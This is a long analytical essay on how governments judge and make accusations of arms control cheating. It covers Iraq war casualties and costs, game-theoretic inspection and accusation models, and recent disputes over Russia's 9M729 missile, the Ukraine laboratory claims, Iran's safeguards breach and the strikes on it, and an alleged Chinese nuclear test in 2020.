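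### What the invasion cost

Estimates of the number of Iraqis killed differ widely. Iraq Body Count, which counts documented deaths, recorded between about 112,000 and 122,000 violent civilian deaths in the ten years after the invasion. Its total is a minimum, because many deaths never reach the press or official records. Household surveys, which extrapolate from a sample, produce higher figures with wide margins of error.

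| Study | Period | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq Family Health Survey (2008) | March 2003 to June 2006 | 151,000 violent deaths |
| Burnham and colleagues in the *Lancet* (2006) | March 2003 to July 2006 | 655,000 excess deaths, 601,000 of them violent |
| Hagopian and colleagues in *PLOS Medicine* (2013) | March 2003 to mid-2011 | 405,000 excess deaths |

Excess deaths are those above the number expected at the pre-war death rate, so they include people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed. The first two studies cover nearly the same period, but their estimates of violent deaths differ by a factor of four. The lower estimate is probably more accurate because it comes from a survey of about 9,300 households, compared with about 1,850 for the *Lancet* study, although frightened families may have concealed some killings from the government's interviewers. Nearly 4,500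 American and 179 British service members also died.

The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2014 that the war had cost the United States $815 billion. Brown University's Costs of War project, which counts interest on borrowing and other indirect spending, put the cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, and at $2.9 trillion by 2050 including future care for veterans. Chilcot's inquiry put Britain's direct costs at £9.2 billion in 2009 prices.

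How much the intelligence contributed to the war's consequences depends on whether the war would have happened without it. Some in the Bush administration had wanted to remove Saddam for years, and Blair told Parliament in 2004 that he could not honestly call getting rid of him a mistake. But both leaders had built their public case on the weapons, and Blair's legal case depended on Iraq's failure to disarm. An honest summary would have said that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons and that the evidence for a nuclear programme was weak. That would have made the votes in Congress and Parliament much harder to win. Britain might well have stayed out. The United States might have gone ahead without Britain, but that is harder to judge.

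The agencies changed some of their procedures, but the loss of trust was harder to repair. The DIA began to attach fabrication warnings to the original reports, and agencies must now check the reliability of human sources before contributing them to a National Intelligence Estimate.

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which had supplied the judgements behind the 2002 dossier, concluded that the Syrian government was very probably responsible. Eight days after the attack, the House of Commons rejected the principle of military action by 285 votes to 272. David Cameron, the prime minister, had told members that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. The Labour opposition also wanted to hear from the UN inspectors first, and many Conservatives doubted that air strikes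 would help. But the government lost by only thirteen votes, so distrust left over from Iraq may well have decided the outcome.

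## Why an innocent state may look guilty: models of accusation and attack

The inquiries into Iraq blamed bad sources, weak reasoning and overconfidence. Several game theorists have found that a government that made none of these mistakes could still accuse or attack an innocent state, partly because an innocent state can have good reasons to leave others in doubt.

Much of this work uses inspection games, which are mathematical models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to break. Each side takes the other's likely choices into account, so the chance of cheating depends partly on how good the inspection is. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the use of these games in arms control to studies of a nuclear test ban in about 1961.

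### When to accuse

O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991) responded to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little doubt as possible. Doubt was common. O'Neill compared the administration's twelve charges against the Soviet Union in 1987 with the Arms Control Association's replies. Six of the disputes, including those over test yields and yellow rain, were about facts, two were about the meaning of treaty language, two were about both, and one was about the terms of a secret understanding. The administration and the association agreed only that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation.

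O'Neill's observer first uses Bayes' rule, as in the opening example, to combine its prior with the strength of the new evidence. This gives a probability of violation, p. The observer then weighs four outcomes. V1 is the value of accusing a cheat, V2 of accusing a compliant state, V3 of staying silent about a cheat, and V4 of staying silent about a compliant state. It should accuse if

p × V1 + (1 − p) × V2 > p × V3 + (1 − p) × V4

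which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > (V4 − V2) / (V1 − V3)

The left side is the odds of a violation. The right side is the harm of a wrong accusation divided by the harm of a missed violation.

Applying the rule also requires knowing how good the monitoring is. In 1979 American intelligence agencies rated a system "high confidence" if it had at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill objected that a government could reach 100 percent by always accusing. He instead described a system by a curve that plots the share of cheats the observer accuses against the share of compliant states it accuses. A worthless system gives a straight diagonal line, and a better one gives a curve that bows further toward the upper left corner, where the observer accuses every cheat and no compliant state. The three cut-offs in the opening table are points on one such curve.

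The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio for evidence that just meets the cut-off at that point. For the middle cut-off in the opening table, the slope is about 1.7. If one state in ten cheats, a state whose score barely crosses that line has only a 16 percent chance of being a cheat, compared with 67 percent for flagged states as a group. A government that can see the scores, and thinks a false accusation and a missed cheat equally bad, should raise the cut-off until a borderline state is as likely to be guilty as innocent. It would then accuse about 1.3 percent of compliant states and miss about 24 percent of cheats.

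### Better monitoring, less certain accusations

O'Neill's main result is that a better system can leave the observer less sure, after an alarm, that a state has cheated. Suppose the system in the opening example improves, so that it flags 95 percent of cheats instead of 90 and 3 percent of compliant states instead of 5. Suppose the improvement also deters most cheating, so that 2 percent of states cheat instead of 10. The middle column shows what would happen if the improvement deterred nobody.

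| Out of 1,000 states | Old system, 10% cheat | New system, 10% cheat | New system, 2% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 90 | 95 | 19 |
| Cheats missed | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Compliant states flagged | 45 | 27 | 29 |
| Chance that a flagged state is cheating | 67% | 78% | 39% |

With the new system and its deterrent effect, a flagged state is probably innocent. Deterrence alone lowers the chance that a flagged state is guilty from 78 to 39 percent. An official who judged the system by how certain he was of guilt after an alarm would prefer the old one. Yet if the observer accused every flagged state, wrong accusations would fall from 4.5 to 2.9 percent of all cases compared with the old system, and missed violations from 1 to 0.1 percent.

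In O'Neill's own example, the chance of cheating is derived from the suspect's incentives. The suspect cheats only if its motive is strong enough to justify the risk, and the observer knows this but not how strong the motive is. The old test flags 30 percent of violations and 20 percent of compliant states, and the new one flags 76 percent of violations and 10 percent of compliant states. With the new test, the probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent, and the probability of guilt after a flag falls from 63 to 50 percent. Under the payoffs he states, the observer's expected benefit rises from about 0 to 0.77. The paper gives 0.73 and 0.89, apparently because it adds the loss from missed violations instead of subtracting it, but the new test is better by both calculations.

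The figure is exactly 50 percent because this observer considers the two errors equally bad. If a flag meant more than even odds of guilt, the observer would always accuse, and fewer states would cheat. If a flag meant less than even odds, the observer would never accuse, and more states would cheat. The two effects balance when the observer accuses after about 62 percent of flags.

The same logic qualifies the 2 percent example. When a flagged state has a 39 percent chance of cheating, an observer should accuse it only if the observer thinks a missed violation is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a wrong accusation. An observer that thinks them equally bad would not accuse. If potential cheats noticed this, more states would cheat until a flagged state was as likely to be cheating as not, which happens when about 3 percent of states cheat.

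An observer could avoid this by binding itself to act on every flag. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) assumes that it can. In the paper's basic model, the observer fixes its cut-off in advance at a level that deters cheating, and its partner complies. Every accusation is therefore false, and the observer knows it. O'Neill doubted that governments would carry out such a threat unless something forced them to. A treaty clause could do so by making an inspection automatic after a flag, and a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken accusation.

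Weissenberger then lets the partner be one of three types: one that always violates, one that always complies, or one that the observer can deter. If the partner is likely enough to be deterrable, the observer should choose its cut-off to deter. Otherwise it should treat the partner's behaviour as fixed and weigh the two errors, as in the accusation rule above. When the partner is very probably a complier, it may be best not to verify at all, since nearly every alarm would be false.

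An improved system can even lead to more cheating. If the improvement mainly removes false alarms, the observer may do best by demanding more evidence before it accuses, and the suspect will anticipate this. In one of O'Neill's examples, the chance of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, but the observer wrongly accuses 10 percent of compliant suspects instead of 24 percent, and it still prefers the new system.

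He also asked whether it counts in a suspect's favour that cheating would have been unusually difficult. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash that resembled a nuclear test in the ocean near southern Africa. Some people doubted that anyone would test a weapon in such rough water, but a state might choose the place for that very reason, to escape suspicion. In O'Neill's model the difficulty always outweighs this advantage, so cheating becomes less likely as it becomes harder, and the observer should demand more evidence. This result supports the seismologists who thought it implausible that Russia had drilled a test shaft under the Kara Sea.

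### Saddam Hussein's reasons for leaving doubt

In these models the suspect can only cheat or comply, but Iraq in 2002 could also have tried harder to prove its innocence. According to *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought that would embolden his enemies to attack. This policy has been called "deterrence by doubt".

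Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, name Iran and Israel as the enemies Saddam Hussein had in mind. They add that he feared losing standing at home and in the Arab world, since many people, even in Iraq's ruling circle, believed he had the weapons. He also expected his government to survive any war because he did not think coalition ground forces would reach the heart of Iraq.

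These accounts are second-hand, and "ambiguity" describes Iraq's conduct only loosely, because its government denied having banned weapons and some of the doubt came from its poor records. But concern about Iran is a plausible motive, since the two countries had fought for most of the 1980s.

Saddam's confidence also misled the Americans. Jelnov and colleagues note that the United States wrongly assumed he knew an invasion was coming. A leader who expects an invasion and still will not cooperate fully looks as though he is hiding something, but the same behaviour is much weaker evidence of guilt if he does not expect one.

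Saddam faced opponents who wanted opposite things from him. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were building up strength. Depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is, the country may do best to reveal nothing. Iran roughly fits the first role and the United States the second.

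### Why poorer intelligence makes attack more likely

Jelnov and colleagues model a weaker state that wants a nuclear bomb and a stronger one that wants to stop it. The weaker state moves first, in secret. It can build a bomb, not build one, or not build one and open its facilities to prove it. If it opens them, the stronger state leaves it alone. If it doesn't, the stronger state's intelligence service reports either "bomb" or "no bomb", and the stronger state decides whether to attack. An attack always destroys any bomb.

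The weaker state is one of two types. Opening up harms both, for instance by making the leader look weak. The type it harms less would still rather open up than be attacked. The type it harms more would rather be attacked, so it never opens up, even when it has nothing to hide. The stronger state does not know which type it faces. Its best outcome is no bomb and no attack, and its worst is leaving a real bomb alone, which it considers even worse than attacking by mistake.

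In the worked example, intelligence is right 80 percent of the time and nine in ten weaker states are the high-cost type. The weaker state's payoff is 1 if it has a bomb that survives, 0.15 if it has no bomb and is left alone, 0.1 if it is attacked by mistake, and 0 if it loses a bomb in an attack. The low-cost type opens its facilities, while the high-cost type builds a bomb 82 percent of the time.

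The stronger state always attacks after a "bomb" report. After a "no bomb" report it still attacks 37.5 percent of the time. It knows that a state that refuses inspection must be the high-cost type, and a single "no bomb" report lowers the probability of a bomb only from 82 to 53 percent. At 53 percent, its expected payoffs from attacking and holding back are equal. If it never attacked after a "no bomb" report, the weaker state would have more reason to gamble on escaping detection.

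So the stronger state can attack an innocent state even when its intelligence is correct. Jelnov and colleagues call this the "disturbing major finding" of the example. But only about 5 percent of all cases involve a high-cost state that has not built a bomb, a correct report and an attack anyway. Including attacks after wrong reports, the stronger state attacks an innocent state in about 8 percent of cases.

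More accurate intelligence changes both sides' behaviour. The second column shows what the formulas give for the same two states when intelligence is right 95 percent of the time.

| Percentage of all cases, except in the last row | Intelligence right 80% of the time | Intelligence right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state builds a bomb | 74% | 6% |
| Weaker state refuses inspection | 90% | 100% |
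| Stronger state attacks | 73% | 9% |
| Stronger state attacks a state with no bomb | 8% | 4% |
| Share of attacks that are mistaken | 11% | 47% |

With the better intelligence, the weaker state rarely risks building a bomb. The stronger state therefore never attacks after a "no bomb" report and sometimes ignores a "bomb" report, because such a report is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. As in O'Neill's model, total mistakes fall, but a larger share of actions are mistakes. The low-cost type also stops opening its facilities, because it can rely on the other side's intelligence to show that it has no bomb. An innocent state has an interest in helping its enemy spy on it.

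With these payoffs, the stronger state stops attacking after "no bomb" reports once its intelligence is right about 86 percent of the time, according to the article's formula (the article prints 82). Below that level, modest improvements in intelligence make the weaker state build more often. The stronger state already attacks after every "bomb" report, and as its intelligence improves it attacks less often after "no bomb" reports, so building becomes a more attractive gamble.

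Whether the other side attacks after a "no bomb" report also depends on how badly the weaker state wants the bomb. On a scale where a surviving bomb is worth 1 to the weaker state, these attacks disappear if the values it places on being left alone without a bomb and on suffering a mistaken attack add up to 1 or more. In the example they add up to only 0.25. A government that is fairly content without a bomb would not face such an attack, however poor the other side's intelligence.

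The model fits Iraq only in part. American agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had banned weapons, so the United States was not ignoring correct intelligence from them when it invaded. The closest match is the inspectors' evidence of March 2003, which was mostly correct but did not stop the war. The attack in the model is also a limited strike, like Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak, which killed 11 people, and a mistaken invasion does far more harm than that.

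### Doubt as a cause of war or a substitute for weapons

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how a state can be attacked by mistake without assuming that its leader would refuse inspections whatever the consequences. If rivals can see a state begin a weapons programme that would shift the balance of power, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is peace. If the programme can be hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it before its rivals can stop it. Knowing this, they may strike without conclusive evidence. An innocent state can be attacked because it cannot convincingly promise not to build the weapon later.

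In this model, better intelligence makes war less likely, because a state that expects detection does not start a weapons program. But inspections might not protect an innocent state. According to Jelnov and colleagues, the stronger state may have other reasons to attack, such as taking the weaker state's resources.

Baliga and Sjöström reach a nearly opposite conclusion about doubt. In their model, the larger power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist. The opportunist attacks a weak country but not one it believes to be armed, unless it thinks that country's leader is "crazy" enough to share weapons with terrorists. The smaller country decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. Inspections are cheap and never wrong, so any harm they do comes from what they reveal.

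If inspections always reveal the truth, the smaller country has a strong reason to arm, because the opportunist will attack if it learns that the country is defenceless. If inspections reveal nothing, the opportunist's doubt about whether the country is armed gives an unarmed country some protection. Weapons that the opportunist doesn't know about can't deter it, so they help only if it attacks. Suppose a programme costs 1 unit, has a 50 percent chance of success, and would produce weapons worth 10 units in a war. The normal type of leader would invest only if it thought the chance of attack was above 20 percent, while the "crazy" type always invests.

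Doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a country they would have left alone had they known it was armed, and others to spare an unarmed one. When weapons are costly enough, doubt reduces arming so much that every type of larger power prefers doubt to full disclosure. When weapons are cheap, the smaller country may arm anyway, and some opportunists would rather know whether it has. The larger power may then benefit from demanding inspections only some of the time, though each demand increases the risk that the smaller country will arm.

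The models differ mainly in what provokes the stronger side to attack.

| Model | When the stronger side wants to attack | Effect of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro | When the other is secretly arming | Tempts the weaker side to arm and the stronger to strike early |
| Jelnov and colleagues | When the other has a bomb or nearly has one | Poor intelligence leads to more bombs and more attacks than good intelligence |
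| Baliga and Sjöström | When the other is unarmed (the opportunist) | Protects the unarmed and can reduce arming |

In 2003 the United States resembled the stronger side in the first two models, and Iran might have been the opportunist in the third. If so, the doubt that protected Saddam from Iran also exposed him to the United States, and he misjudged which danger was greater.

### What the models leave out

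Each model treats a government as a single decision-maker, although real governments can be as divided as the American agencies were over Soviet test yields. A leader may also fear the blame for missing a real weapon more than the blame for a mistaken war, even if the country would suffer more from the war. Changing the payoffs can account for this, but the model then finds what is best for the leader rather than the country. Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge that domestic and foreign audiences could substantially change the payoffs.

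The models also leave out deliberate exaggeration. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, both sides know how accurate the intelligence is, and nobody misrepresents it to a parliament or an ally. O'Neill observed that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations hoping to weaken the agreements. Outsiders can learn little from an accusation if the accuser would have made it whatever the evidence.

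Governments often do not know how accurate their intelligence is. If the chance of a bomb is 6 percent, as in the table above, a "bomb" report from a source that is right 95 percent of the time raises it to 53 percent, but one from a source that is right 60 percent of the time raises it only to 8 percent. A government that overrates its sources, as the United States overrated Curveball, will make more mistakes than these models predict.

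The observer in O'Neill's model can only accuse or stay silent, so it cannot ask for a visit like the one that settled the doubts about Kumchang-ri. When the chance of cheating is 39 percent, asking for a visit would usually be the sensible choice. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, before the stronger state receives its intelligence report, the weaker state must decide whether to open up. It cannot reconsider as the danger grows, though Iraq partly did so in November 2002.

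## Accusations since 2013: Russia, Ukraine, Iran and China

Governments have made four major accusations of arms control cheating since 2013. The United States was right that Russia had a banned missile. Russia never substantiated its charge that Ukraine was helping to make germ weapons. The case against Iran combined a sound legal finding with a doubtful claim about a bomb. The charge that China tested a nuclear device in 2020 remains unproven.

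### The Russian cruise missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. In July 2014 the State Department told Congress that Russia had broken the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile. It did not name the missile or say where and when Russia had tested it. Moscow might have learned from such details how the Americans had found out.

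Some arms control specialists had called the early charges baseless, and they had good grounds in the case of the RS-26, a ballistic missile that American newspapers and members of Congress had pointed to in 2013. Russia had flown it about 2,000 kilometres, but also more than 5,500 kilometres. The treaty classed a ballistic missile by its longest test flight, so the RS-26 was a lawful intercontinental missile. Washington later made clear that it meant a different weapon, so the sceptics' argument about the RS-26 did not refute the government's charge.

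A long cruise missile flight could also be legal. The treaty let each side test sea-launched missiles on land from a fixed launcher meant only for testing. Russia was developing such missiles for its navy, so a long flight over Russian territory did not by itself show that Russia had cheated.

American officials gave the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. A year later Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, publicly explained the accusation. He said Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either set of tests could pass for lawful testing, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly a forbidden distance. The argument holds only if both sets of tests used the same missile, and Coats did not publish the data that would have let outsiders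 check.

Russia denied the charge and for years asked which missile the Americans meant. Once they named it, Moscow said the 9M729 existed but could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell a missile's range from a static display. Inspectors could have put an upper limit on the range by measuring the fuel tank, but they could not do so at the display.

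Russia made counter-charges, the most serious being that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that these launchers lacked the equipment to do so. On 18 August 2019, two weeks after the treaty ended, the American military used a launcher of the same family to fire a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. The test did not prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty, but Russia's concern was more plausible than Washington had made it sound.

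In December 2018 the foreign ministers of the NATO countries jointly concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Their agreement carries more weight than that of the allies who repeated a single source, Curveball, before the Iraq war. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence supported the finding, and Germany, which badly wanted to save the treaty, had no motive to exaggerate. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

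The war in Ukraine produced further evidence. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Another Ukrainian official said that Russia had launched 23 of the missiles since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is an interested party, and a flight in 2025 cannot prove what the missile could do a decade earlier. But if its range had been limited to 480 kilometres, as Russia said, it would have needed a thorough redesign to fly two and a half times as far.

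Sceptics in 2014 were reasonable to ask for evidence, especially after Iraq. By 2019 the United States had named the missile and given a specific account of the tests, and governments that had opposed the Iraq war had confirmed the charge. Anyone who still called it baseless was discounting that evidence. Because the United States had kept its evidence secret, a true accusation looked weak for more than four years, and Russia deployed the missile during that time.

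The United States was right that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, but that did not settle how it should respond. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended the US withdrawal from the treaty in a speech reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that Russian violations had put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, and that its own missiles of the formerly banned ranges were near deployment. Russia had announced in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by its voluntary moratorium on deploying such missiles. The United States is removing the disadvantage, but no treaty limits or inspections now restrain either side's missiles of these ranges.

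### The laboratories in Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found evidence of an American-backed germ weapons programme there. Its Defence Ministry published documents that it said showed Ukrainian laboratories destroying cultures of plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases on the day of the invasion. Later versions of the accusation included migratory birds that would carry infections into Russia and drones that would release infected mosquitoes.

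The accusation started from a real programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure leftover Soviet weapons and dangerous materials, and in 2005 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry to make the country's laboratories safer and better at detecting outbreaks. The Pentagon says it spent about $200 million over the following years and supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. Some of these held dangerous microbes, as public health and veterinary laboratories do in most countries.

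The destroyed cultures were poor evidence of a weapons programme. An ordinary laboratory in the path of an army has good reason to destroy its plague samples, and so does a secret weapons laboratory, so the destruction fits both explanations about equally. The World Health Organization had also advised Ukraine to destroy such samples to prevent leaks. Several biologists, some of them Russian, read the published lists and said they described ordinary collections, with no strains specific to weapons.

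Russian forces also occupied Kherson from March to November 2022, which gave them ample time to search a diagnostic laboratory there that the United States had supported. Russia exhibited documents from the occupied areas but never a germ weapon or equipment for making one.

Russia took its accusation that Ukraine had a biological weapons programme to the UN Security Council on 11 March 2022. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council that the UN knew of no such programme. UN officials also said they had no mandate or capacity to investigate the claims. The Secretary-General's Mechanism, which grew out of the yellow rain dispute, covers the alleged use of biological weapons, and Russia was mostly alleging their development.

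Russia then turned to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors but lets a member call a meeting to discuss a complaint. Cuba had done this in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members reached no definite conclusion. The United States and Ukraine gave detailed replies at the meeting Russia called in August and September 2022, which also ended without agreement.

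In October Russia became the first country to use the convention's last resort, a formal complaint to the Security Council, and proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The abstentions are better evidence of how persuasive Russia's case was, because the three opponents had an interest in the result. Countries such as India and Brazil, which had avoided taking sides over the war, were not persuaded to support the proposal.

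An inquiry could still have done some good. Refusing one let Russia claim that the West had something to hide, and Kumchang-ri had shown that a visit can dispel a suspicion. But the accuser at Kumchang-ri controlled none of the evidence, whereas Russia was occupying part of Ukraine and shelling much of the rest, and could have altered the laboratories it held.

Russian officials kept repeating the charge about Ukraine after it had failed. The State Department makes a similar charge in its 2025 compliance report, which says that Russia maintains an offensive germ weapons programme, but the public text gives little that outsiders can test. The main difference between the two accusations is that Russia inherited the large illegal Soviet programme, while nothing comparable is known about independent Ukraine.

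### The germ warfare charge of 1952

Soviet documents show that Moscow had supported a similar fabricated charge before. On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, accused the United States of dropping infected insects on his country. China backed the accusation within days and soon said that American aircraft were also spreading disease over Chinese territory.

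Many people outside the communist countries found this plausible. Japan's Unit 731 had killed thousands of people in China with germ experiments and attacks, and after 1945 the United States had spared its leaders from prosecution in exchange for their data. China displayed insects, small animals and bacterial cultures. Captured American airmen confessed to germ attacks but retracted their confessions after their release. An international commission, whose best-known member was the British biochemist Joseph Needham, concluded that the attacks had taken place, but it relied heavily on specimens and testimony that its Chinese hosts supplied.

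The United States denied the charge and asked for an investigation by the International Committee of the Red Cross. China and North Korea refused, and in July 1952 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution in the Security Council calling for the investigation.

A Japanese newspaper obtained documents from the Soviet archives, and scholars published them in English in 1998. In a message to Mao Zedong in May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the new Soviet leaders said that false information had misled them and that the accusations were "fictitious". Other documents describe how Soviet advisers helped to stage infected areas for the foreign investigators.

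Outside scholars have not been able to examine the original documents, which a researcher copied by hand. The men who wrote them were also fighting over Stalin's succession, and some wanted to discredit a former security minister by blaming him for the affair. But they are unlikely to have invented a fraud that embarrassed their own state in a message to its closest ally. A Chinese source later supported the documents. Wu Zhili, who had directed the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea, called the whole affair a false alarm in an essay published after his death.

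By his account, the charge began with frightened soldiers who reported insects on the snow. If so, it started as a mistake and later became knowingly false, as officials fabricated evidence for what their leaders had already announced. Haig's staff also looked for evidence after his Berlin speech on yellow rain, but nobody has shown that they faked any. China and North Korea have never withdrawn the 1952 charge.

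The Russian charge of 2022 resembles the later stage of this affair. Russian officials had a real American programme to misdescribe, and the charge helped to justify a war that Russia had already started. No leaked minute or message shows what Russian leaders believed, so the evidence that they were lying is circumstantial. They may have believed some of it, since governments that have run secret germ weapons programmes may be quick to suspect others. The officials who presented the story of the infected birds are much less likely to have had grounds to believe it.

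### Iran: the finding and the bomb

Two claims about Iran were conflated in June 2025. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors made a legal finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. The Israeli and American governments claimed that Iran was about to have a nuclear weapon.

The Board passed its resolution on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Its grounds were that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, according to the IAEA report reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

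The finding was well supported. Some of the leads came from an archive that Israeli agents stole in Tehran in 2018, and Iran called that material forged. But the IAEA's inspectors took their own samples and found man-made uranium particles at sites where Iran had declared no nuclear work. Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted the particles. It offered no evidence that convinced the agency, and planting would not explain why Iran cleaned up or demolished some of the sites before the inspectors arrived. Much of the suspected work dated from before 2004, however, so the finding concerned Iran's honesty about its past more than any current effort to build a bomb.

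Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had taken new steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a weapon within a year or even a few months. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

American intelligence agencies had reached a different judgement. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the programme he suspended in 2003. When asked about this a few days into the war, President Trump said he did not care what she had said. CNN reported an American estimate that Iran was up to three years from being able to build a bomb and deliver it to a target. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort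 to make a weapon.

Much of the disagreement was over what "close" meant. Iran was very close to having the material for a bomb. It held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stock contained 264 kilograms of the fissile isotope, uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb, so Iran would have had enough for about ten. Most enrichment work comes at the start, when uranium-235 is rare. By the standard formula, uranium at 60 percent has already received about 99 percent of the work needed to reach the 90 percent that weapon designers prefer.

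Iran still had to complete the last enrichment step, turn the uranium gas into metal, build a device around it and, for a usable weapon, fit it to a missile. Above all, its leaders had to decide to build a weapon. Israel said it had new intelligence about secret work on components, but it published too little for outsiders to judge, and American intelligence agencies still believed that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon.

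The Israeli claim was therefore probably exaggerated, though Iran had done much to invite it. No civilian reactor that Iran was running needed such a stock, and Iran would have enriched uranium in the same way whether it meant to build a bomb or to stay just short of one as a bargaining chip. Iran's leaders, like Saddam Hussein, gained leverage from the doubt and also bore its risk, but unlike him they had the material, in known quantities under IAEA seals and cameras, and inspectors could have noticed any further enrichment.

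The war ended that monitoring. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board demanded a full account of the uranium.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear sites. In September the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

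As of November 2026 the inspectors had seen nothing in Iran since February except the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Grossi wrote in his report of 13 November that the agency "is not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. Inspectors with no access would have to write the same about an honest state, so this is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. Iran's refusal is also weaker evidence of guilt than it would have been before the attacks, because a government under bombardment has reason to hide the location of its uranium from everyone.

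The four Western governments that spoke jointly at the Board that month treated the refusal as a continuing breach. They said that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran, Russia and China had declared the day before that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended. The Western governments have the better legal case, since the IAEA holds that nothing permits a suspension. But nobody has proposed a convincing way to assure Iran that the inspectors' reports would not help its attackers choose their next targets.

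Supporters of the strikes can point to real damage. In October Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. But for about 18 months the IAEA has been unable to track a stock of uranium that it used to account for by the kilogram. If Iran's new leaders decided to build a bomb at a secret site, outsiders would probably have less warning than in early June 2025.

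### China and the signal of 22 June 2020

In the 6 February 2026 speech in which he defended leaving the INF Treaty, DiNanno said that China "conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020". He added that the Chinese army had hidden its tests by decoupling because it knew they broke China's commitments. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not give the yield of the 2020 test.

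In its 2019 compliance report, the US government had already said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", according to the Arms Control Association, and it used stronger language in the 2020 report. But the April 2025 edition did not mention tests like those DiNanno described, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026). The government may have kept them in a secret annex, since a former senior official told CNN that it had declassified the information about the 2020 test, as KRDO reported. Or it may have reached its conclusion later.

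Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network, replied on the day of the speech. He said that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 that was consistent with a nuclear test, and that closer analysis had not changed that finding (CTBTO 2026). He noted that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

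On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the test took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a seismic magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then confirmed in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at that time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, because a real signal can be too faint to identify.

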